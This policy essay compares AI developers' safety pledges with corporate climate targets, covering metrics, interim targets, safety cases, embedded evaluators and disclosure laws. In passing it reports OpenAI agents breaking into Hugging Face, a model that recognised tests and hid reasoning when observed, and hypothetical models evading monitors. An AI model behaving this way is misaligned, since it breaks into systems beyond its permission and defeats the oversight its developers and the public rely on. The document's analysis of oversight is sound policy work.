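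According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own perplexity values, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Even with better data, perplexity would measure only what a model can do. Two models with the same perplexity could have very different safeguards. Perplexity might therefore show when a new safeguard should be ready, but not whether it works.

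### Dating inputs and actions

A developer can still set dates for things it controls, such as research spending, staffing, security and published tests. Climate analysts proposed similar targets where emissions totals were misleading. NewClimate Institute's "transition-specific alignment targets" each measure one change that an industry has to make. A carmaker might set a target for the share of its sales that are zero-emission vehicles, and a clothing company one for renewable electricity use in its suppliers' factories. The institute found that five indicators or fewer could often cover a large majority of scope 3 emissions in the car, technology, fashion and food industries.

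Brackwell could promise to buy 30 per cent of its steel from near-zero-emission mills by 2030. Unlike an estimate based on spending, this figure would change if Brackwell switched to a cleaner mill, and carbon credits couldn't improve it.

NewClimate Institute meant these action targets to complement emissions targets, not replace them. It warned that data may be scarce, that companies in the same industry differ, and that everyone must first agree on what "near-zero emission steel" means. AI developers would face the same problems and a more basic one, uncertainty about which actions to target. Engineers know that cars must stop burning petrol for emissions to reach zero, so a rising share of electric cars is progress towards that goal. Researchers have no comparable agreement about which practices would make very capable AI safe, so a developer could meet every action target and later find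 that it had chosen the wrong actions.

Developers' recent claims show why the choice of measure matters. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic, which he runs, had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, a phrase that could mean 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

Anthropic's staffing figures from November are more specific, but news reports give different versions of them. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company had moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), dozens had already moved and more than 100 others were due to follow. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal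 systems. Without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain, an outsider can't tell whether the number reflects thorough repairs or very insecure systems.

The speed of a company's response to safety alerts would be a more useful measure of safety than a headcount. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of what its models do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Every six months, OpenAI could publish the share of alerts that met these limits, although the figure would leave out any violation that the monitors missed.

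A good test result might show only how a model behaves under observation. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that testers found OpenAI's Astra model could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

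| Measure | Figure a developer could publish every six months | What the figure could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Share of research computing power used for safety | Product work under a safety label |
| Staffing | Full-time safety posts on a stated day | Staff without the computing power they need |
| Security | Outside testers' success rate in simulated thefts of model weights | Weak points that the testers didn't try |
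| Monitoring | Share of alerts handled within 30 minutes | Violations that raised no alert |
| Evaluations | Results of the same tests on every new model | A model that behaves better when it recognises a test |

### Three doublings a year

The SBTi's revised standard normally gives a company five years to reach a near-term target. At the SBTi's earlier minimum rate of 4.2 per cent a year, a company would cut 21 per cent of its base-year emissions in that time. Brackwell would still be recognisably the same company at the end of the five years.

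AI models change much faster. METR measures their progress by the length of the tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each published estimates that this length doubles about every four months. The table assumes this rate holds.

| Time between checks | Doublings | Growth in task length |
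|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| One year | 3 | 8 times |
| Two years | 6 | 64 times |
| Five years | 15 | 32,768 times |

If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow from one working day to eight in a year, and to about 130 years of one person's work in five years. The five-year figure is better read as a warning against five-year targets than as a forecast. That warning doesn't depend on the exact rate, because task length would still grow about 180-fold in five years if it doubled every eight months.

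A model that can work alone for eight days may be able to do things that the developer's existing safeguards were not designed to stop, even though it isn't eight times as dangerous as a model that can work for one day. A target that was demanding when the developer set it could therefore be irrelevant by the time it falls due.

The rate can also change between checks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Suppose a developer wants a safeguard ready before three more doublings and sets a deadline twelve months away. If the doubling time immediately falls from four months to two, a safeguard finished on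 the deadline will be six months late.

A company can also keep to a date without much effect on the risk that worries it. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei called this delay of at least six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. He thought the true figure was slightly higher than his model suggested.

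Amodei was describing the harm to Anthropic's competitive position, and Lifland was describing the effect on capabilities, so both could be right. Lifland's estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and he wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Still, the gap between six weeks and three days shows why a target needs to cover the activity that drives the risk.

### Conditions that move with capability

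A conditional target must be met when a model reaches a given capability, whether that takes three months or three years. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a field such as cybersecurity. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development.

OpenAI's November post proposed a series of such conditions for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would concern their ability to monitor a model reliably. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay in which Pachocki urged developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold.

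The SBTi's formula gives the amount a company may emit each year. Similarly, Pachocki's scheme would give the quality of monitoring a developer must achieve at each level of perplexity. These requirements would be interim targets tied to capability instead of dates. But OpenAI's post specified neither the thresholds nor the required quality of monitoring, so the scheme can't yet produce a target.

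A conditional pledge depends on someone noticing that a model has reached the capability threshold. METR found that company policies typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, but a test can still miss a capability. Companies can also write exceptions into their pledges. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. And if no model reaches the threshold for two years, outsiders may hear nothing until then and can't tell whether the developer is preparing the safeguard or has forgotten about it.

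Setting both a date and a condition for a target can guard against progress that is faster or slower than expected. An invented AI developer, Tarnley, might promise that its model weights will withstand a simulated theft by outside testers by 30 June 2027, or before it trains a model above an agreed capability threshold, whichever comes first. If research moves quickly and Tarnley wants to pass the threshold in March, the test is due in March, but if progress slows, Tarnley must still take it by the end of June.

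Anthropic's training delay combines the two more loosely. The company will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress, but it decides for itself whether that progress is enough.

Amodei (2026) has also proposed a waiting period triggered by an event. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists a speed limit among five principles for legislation, under which a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

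Such a rule doesn't require anyone to predict when the next model will be ready. An outsider could use a log to check the number of days, but someone would still have to judge whether a model was "significantly" more capable than the last.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Roadmap is the closest existing example of interim targets for AI safety. The company set its first goals on 19 February 2026 and described them as a "forcing function" to get departments to work together. Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the wording of the goals the company has since completed, changed or dropped. The table lists those that had ended by 19 October.

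| Goal | Target date | Pass mark | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | One to three projects begun, with further goals for each | Two begun by 2 April |
| Review customer data retention | 1 April 2026 | An internal report, then a new goal or a decision not to set one | Report finished on 29 March; no new goal |
| Propose AI policies | 1 July 2026 | Publication of "ambitious" proposals | Declared complete on 8 July |
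| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | An inventory of components, with early estimates of cost and time | "Broadly achieved" |
| Trace a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | A prototype | Achieved |
| Check that training follows Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Several processes in operation | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Improve internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Results at least as good as those of outside participants | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |

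The red-teaming goal had the clearest pass mark. Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders for successful attacks through a bug bounty, and it promised to build an internal method that would find attacks on its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the bounty participants combined.

Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The bounties covered eight questions and three generations of filters, for 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. This is a much better test than counting red-teamers, because people outside the company set the level to beat. But it measures how well Anthropic finds weaknesses in its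 filters, and the company could pass without fixing any of them. Anthropic also ran the comparison and judged the result.

The other pass marks mostly required a document, a prototype or the start of a project. That is reasonable for research, where nobody can promise a discovery by a set date, but it makes the completion rate a weak measure of how much safer the company's models have become.

The record of changes is unusually good because anyone can see the old date, the new date and the reason. On 5 May, ten days before the plan for a secure research environment was due, Anthropic moved the deadline back by four and a half months and said it wanted to put its resources into broader security improvements. At the estimated rate of progress, task length would slightly more than double during the delay.

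The log also shows that Anthropic retired its only alignment goal in October, 18 days after it was due. The goal concerned whether training follows the Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. The company said it had done less red-teaming of its own alignment arguments than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running a new check on its training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Outsiders can't tell whether the check was unnecessary or too weak to find problems.

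Anthropic kept a promise to update its public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Otherwise the October Roadmap had no dated alignment goal. Five goals remained open, all with dates:

- a policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators, due on 15 December 2026;
- automated investigations of attacks, due on 1 January 2027;
- central records of Anthropic's AI development, searched by AI for signs of trouble, due on 1 January 2027;
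- a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why Anthropic decided against one, due on 15 January 2027;
- "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, due on 1 July 2027.

In the Roadmap, Anthropic also forecasts that its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. If the forecast is right, the broadest security goal could fall due several months after the capability arrives. A "whichever comes first" clause would have brought that deadline forward.

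Anthropic says it will strive not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them, but it can change them at any time. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company calls them public goals rather than commitments. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Roadmap of its goals, but missing a goal doesn't breach the policy. A company with an SBTi-approved target also faces no penalty for missing it, but can't choose a new base year or lower the minimum emissions cut to suit itself.

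### Safety cases as a condition for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

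In a safety case for a training run, a developer might claim that the model can't reach the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company isolates its training systems from the internet with several layers of barriers and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The developer would present the results of such tests as evidence, explain why the attacks resemble what the new model might attempt, and list the remaining doubts. If a reviewer rejected the argument, the run would stop.

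The proposal therefore has two things that most voluntary AI pledges lack, a clear point when the duty applies and a consequence for failing, but it has no pass mark. Emissions can be measured against a limit, whereas a reviewer must judge whether an argument is good enough. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", a phrase that could justify restarting after almost any successful test. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company wants international standards to define high-quality evidence and set baselines for safeguards.

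In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, it said it had introduced them and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. A review at each stage is a weaker requirement than a complete safety case before each training run continues, so these statements don't show that OpenAI has fully adopted its own proposal.

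In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) rejects the approach, at least for now. His main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects this to lead to "safetywashing", in which companies continue dangerous development with the reviewers' approval. The SBTi's validation of Shein's target, which Hans and Mooldijk criticised, suggests that this worry is realistic even where reviewers can measure emissions in tonnes.

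Westover also argues that blocking deployment comes too late and does nothing to prevent the theft of a company's research. OpenAI's version partly addresses this objection because it would apply during training. It doesn't address the objection about judgement, and it would probably make the judgement harder because reviewers would be assessing a model whose abilities were still changing.

Lifland, who like Westover writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sees more promise in limits on the computing power that developers use for AI research. Computing power is measured in units that can be added up across companies, so a regulator could set a total and divide it, much as the SBTi divides a carbon budget. But there is no scientific estimate of what the total should be. A limit would also slow all developers without showing that any particular model was safe, so developers would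 still need tests and safety cases.

### Rewriting "we will invest in safety research"

The promise to invest in safety research has none of the features of Brackwell's 2030 target, but a developer could add most of them. Suppose Tarnley used 50 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) for research in the second half of 2026, and 2 million of them, or 4 per cent, went to safety research. Tarnley could rewrite its promise as follows, with invented values.

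| Part | Tarnley's target |
|---|---|
| Definition | Safety research is work whose main purpose is to find, prevent or correct dangerous behaviour in AI models. Routine product checks don't count. |
| Metric | Safety research as a share of all research computing, in chip-hours |
| Baseline | 4% in July to December 2026 |
| Boundary | All chips that Tarnley owns or rents, except those that serve customers |
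| Six-monthly values | 6% in the first half of 2027, 8% in the second half, 10% in the first half of 2028 and 12% in the second half |
| Failure test | Tarnley fails if it misses any value or publishes no figure within 60 days. If it changes the definition, it must recalculate the baseline and all earlier results. |

Unlike OpenAI's superalignment pledge, this target has a published baseline and interim values, so an outsider would know by the end of August 2027 whether Tarnley had missed the first interim value. Not reporting would count as a miss, so Tarnley couldn't simply stop reporting, as many companies did with their 2020 climate targets.

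Tarnley could still meet the target without making its models safer. Suppose it already uses 3 million chip-hours to train its chatbot to follow instructions more closely. This work improves the product, but Tarnley could argue that an obedient model is also safer. If it counts the work as safety research, its safety total rises from 2 million to 5 million chip-hours, or 10 per cent of the 50 million. Tarnley would then meet every value up to June 2028 without running a new experiment. The recalculation rule would expose an open change of definition, because the baseline would also rise to 10 per cent, but it wouldn't catch a manager who gradually rewrote each project's stated purpose.

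A company could also meet its target by changing the boundary of what it counts. If Tarnley moved 20 million chip-hours of work on training data to the division that serves customers, its research total would fall to 30 million. The same 2 million chip-hours of safety research would then be 6.7 per cent of the total, enough to meet the first value. Brackwell could do something similar by changing how it counts the pressing plant it partly owns.

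Even if Tarnley reports honestly, its safety research may fall behind its models. Suppose its total research computing grows eightfold, to 400 million chip-hours, by the second half of 2028. Safety research at 12 per cent would then use 48 million, 24 times as much as in 2026. Task length would grow 64-fold over two years at the estimated rate. Nobody knows how much safety research a given gain in capability requires, so comparing the two figures can't show whether the research is keeping up.

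Tarnley's researchers might also discover that its newest model can evade the company's monitors, and its managers might release the model anyway. The company would then have spent the money well and met its target without making the public any safer.

A target for research therefore needs a condition based on results. Before Tarnley trains a model above the agreed capability threshold, someone could plant 200 violations in its systems, such as an AI agent copying files it has no permission to use. If the company's monitors caught fewer than 190, Tarnley would have to delay the training run. Relabelling research wouldn't help it pass. However, the ten violations the monitors are allowed to miss could still be the most dangerous, and Tarnley could make the test easy if it chose the violations itself.

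## Validation, disclosure and removal for AI safety pledges

An outside evaluator could fix one problem with the monitoring test at Tarnley, the invented AI developer, by choosing the 200 planted violations itself. It could include the most dangerous kinds and hide them from the company's engineers. Counting how many the monitors caught would be verification, because the evaluator would be checking something that had already happened. Validation is harder because the evaluator would have to decide whether catching 190 of the 200 is good enough to justify training a more capable model.

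The SBTi can settle the equivalent question by arithmetic, so two reviewers who apply its 4.2 per cent rule to the same company should reach the same answer. AI safety has no agreed pathway to derive a pass mark from. If a reviewer thought Tarnley's monitors should catch 198 violations, Tarnley could reply that this was only an opinion.

### Judging a target without a pathway

Evaluators can disagree with a company about whether it has reached one of its own thresholds. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly half a year of one person's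 work.

METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. One calculation, based on Anthropic's own index of test results, gave 1.9. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. In the public version of its August Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose, Anthropic said the speed-up was large "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

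In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who read the later findings as a sign that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

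An interim target tied to capability has the same weakness, because someone must decide when the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic and METR looked at much of the same evidence but reached different conclusions. The outside review was still useful, because without it the public would have known only Anthropic's view.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is premature, because their safety claims are mostly too imprecise to confirm or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could help write standards, and readers could judge the investigators' work.

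Her approach would replace a validator's approval with an open scientific argument. This suits a young field, but a bank or customer can't easily use an argument the way it uses the SBTi's label.

Until researchers agree on more, an evaluator could compare a target with the best result any developer has achieved. If a rival's monitors caught 196 of 200 similar violations, Tarnley would have to explain why it promised only 190. The comparison wouldn't show that 196 was safe, because the whole industry might be inadequate. In the study that scored 12 safety frameworks, even a company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have earned only about half the marks. But such a floor would stop a company from setting a target well below what others can do.

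California's AB 1405 provides for a public registry of AI auditors, which could help customers and courts find out who has examined a developer. But a registry would not set a standard, so a registered auditor could still approve a weak target. The word "auditor" has caused confusion before. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone.

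### What evaluators can see

In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators could, among other things, check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Of the evaluators' possible tasks, this check is the most important for voluntary pledges.

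Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic offers three levels of access:

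- At the lowest, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is at this level.
- At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can remove confidential details.
- At the highest, which so far only METR has, they get employee-like access and similar publication rights.

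OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

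In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so their work may not show whether the company has kept its pledges.

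One advantage of the narrow scope is that it produces claims an evaluator can test. For example, Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use, and one confirmed attempt would disprove the claim that they have not. An evaluator could not test a statement such as "We take safety seriously" in this way. OpenAI could add a fifth project of the same kind, in which an evaluator reports whether the company has kept each promise it set a date for.

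### What evaluators can publish

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic had softened its position by the time it announced its agreement with METR, which lets it require narrow redactions but not veto findings.

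Redactions can still remove most of the evidence. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because a faster race could make everyone less safe. But the same details are also commercially valuable to Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell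 which reason explains a given redaction.

A carbon auditor has an easier task because they can publish Brackwell's total emissions in tonnes without revealing its fuel bills, which may be confidential. For AI, a second evaluator could read the unredacted report and announce whether they reached the same conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but would no longer depend on one team's judgement.

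Evaluators may also hold back without formally redacting anything. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, stood by their findings but disclosed that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers has a reason to stay on good terms with them if it needs their invitation to investigate.

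Employees can fill in what documents leave out, if they feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account. Whichever side is right, other employees may now say less. Apollo's agreement allows it to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

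Developers have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to several developers would be a more attractive target than one that tests only released models.

### Who pays the evaluators

Validation fees gave the SBTi a financial interest in attracting applicants. Evaluators who charge AI developers have a stronger conflict of interest, because a few large clients could supply most of their income and each client chooses its evaluator.

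According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR relies on outside funding and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

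Accenture and Anthropic also have other business together. They have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires independence and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

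Suppose the six companies that signed the White House Accord each paid $20 million a year into a pooled fund run by a third party, which assigned evaluators to companies and renewed their contracts. An evaluator that criticised Tarnley would then lose nothing if Tarnley disliked the report. The fund would have to assign evaluators as well as pay them, because a company that picks its own evaluator can choose a lenient one even if the fund pays.

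### Reporting by date and by release

Companies with climate targets report once a year, while AI developers report mainly when they release a model. The report is usually a system card, which describes the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. Reporting at release suits AI better than annual reporting because models change so much within a year.

A system card leaves out models that the developer uses only internally. Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. According to the card, METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that the company hadn't released. If a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release but uses it for its own research, reporting tied to releases won't cover that model, even though it is the most important one to report on.

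Anthropic's Risk Reports fill some of this gap, because they assess risks from internal use and don't have to wait for a launch. Outside reviewers can see more than the public. METR's review of a Risk Report dated February 2026 drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and on five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

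Laws now require some reporting too. The table sets out what each arrangement requires a company to disclose about its own promises.

| Arrangement | When the company reports | Progress against its own promises | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | With a new model | Whatever the company chooses to include | Common practice among developers |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Periodically, including February and August 2026 | Whether its models have reached its own risk thresholds | Required by Anthropic's policy |
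| California's SB 53 | With each new model, and after serious incidents | No regular public account, but it must follow its framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Within 72 hours of a safety incident | No regular public account, but it must follow its framework | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits | An outside check every year | Audits begin in 2028 |
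| EU code of practice | Before a model goes on the market, then yearly | Breaches of its framework, reported to the regulator | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |

California made the largest change to the status of voluntary promises. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, SB 53 legally requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

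But the company still writes the framework and can change it. SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any significant change within 30 days, so it can't quietly delete a commitment, but it can still weaken or drop one. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law also doesn't cover promises that a company makes outside its framework. If Tarnley put its target for safety research in a blog post and missed the 6 per cent value for early 2027, SB 53 would not require it to disclose the miss.

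The EU code covers more of a company's record. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year and record any cases where they didn't follow them, with the reasons. The review goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see it. The code also requires developers to estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest existing risk tier, so that authorities can prepare. This estimate is the closest thing to an interim date in these laws and codes, although it doesn't set a deadline for safeguards.

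Illinois's annual audits would come closest to the verification that climate standards require. They would be most useful if auditors compared a developer's conduct with each promise in its framework and published the results. But models may be far more capable by the time the audits start.

None of these arrangements has a direct equivalent of the rule in IFRS S2, the climate disclosure standard, that a company with a climate target must disclose its performance against that target. Lawmakers could add such a rule without setting any targets themselves. A developer that had published a dated safety goal would have to publish the result within, say, 60 days of the due date, wherever it had first announced the goal. It could combine these results with a report every six months on all its models, including unreleased ones, and a further report with each release.

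### A list of lapsed pledges

The SBTi could mark a commitment as removed because companies had asked to be on its register and had accepted a deadline. AI safety pledges have no such register. METR lists the frameworks that the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments have published, but neither METR nor anyone else can expel a company from those commitments.

A public list could work without that power if it recorded facts instead of revoking membership. Each entry would give the pledge's original wording, its due date, any later changes, the company's explanation and a status such as "kept", "late", "changed" or "dropped". METR would be an awkward choice to run the list because it needs developers to give it access. A university or campaign group that never asks for access would have less to lose by naming a company.

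Some entries would be hard to judge, such as Altman's promise on evaluators. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed see the November agreements as a retreat from that promise, while OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. The promise had no date, so it couldn't be marked as late. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The person keeping the list would then only have to check whether that evidence existed.

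The list is easier to use when the field is small. When the SBTi removed 239 companies' net-zero commitments in one day, most of the companies received little attention. The news media had also reported only three of 88 admitted failures to meet 2020 climate targets. A journalist could read 20 entries in an hour, and the press already follows the largest AI developers closely, so it would probably notice if an AI developer missed a published date.

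The opposite argument is that one departure matters far more in a small field. More than 11,000 companies have targets validated by the SBTi, so losing one barely changes the total. The Accord has only six signatories, and the one that leaves may also be the company with the most capable model. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had more than 140 members, yet it never recovered after the six largest American banks left.

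AI safety pledges can also depend on one another. Suppose Tarnley and four rivals each promise not to train above an agreed threshold until they have passed the monitoring test, unless a competitor does so first. If one rival breaks its promise, the other four are free to train too. The list would show one lapsed pledge and four kept ones, even though all five companies were now training dangerous models. OpenAI's framework contains an exception of this sort, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

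Easy monitoring therefore helps most with promises that a company can keep whatever its rivals do, such as publishing a framework, hiring an evaluator or reporting a figure every six months. A bad entry on the list would be embarrassing, and compliance would cost little. Monitoring helps much less with an expensive promise to delay a model, because every developer would immediately see a rival break it and might respond by doing the same.

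A developer can withdraw from the Seoul commitments, but it can't opt out of SB 53 while the law covers it. Only a rule that covers all competitors can remove the option of leaving. Anthropic made a version of this argument around the February 2025 Paris summit, when it said governments needed to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans.

### Liability for safety claims

Companies that missed their climate targets faced almost no penalties, and a list of lapsed AI pledges might not lead to any either. But the law can punish a false statement even where it can't enforce a promise. California's SB 53 bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their frameworks, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation,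 a small sum for companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which shows that a voluntary promise can become enforceable once a company publishes it. Tom's Guide reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, which an official confirmed in September 2026. To treat AI safety pledges the same way as privacy policies, the agency would have to show that a misleading safety claim was likely to affect customers' choices. That could be hard, because most people who use a chatbot have never read its developer's safety framework.

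Investors may have a stronger claim. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Buyers in a US initial public offering can sue the company over a false statement of important fact in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive. The extra legal protection for forecasts doesn't apply to initial offerings. A safety statement that carried little risk on a company blog could therefore become costly in a prospectus.

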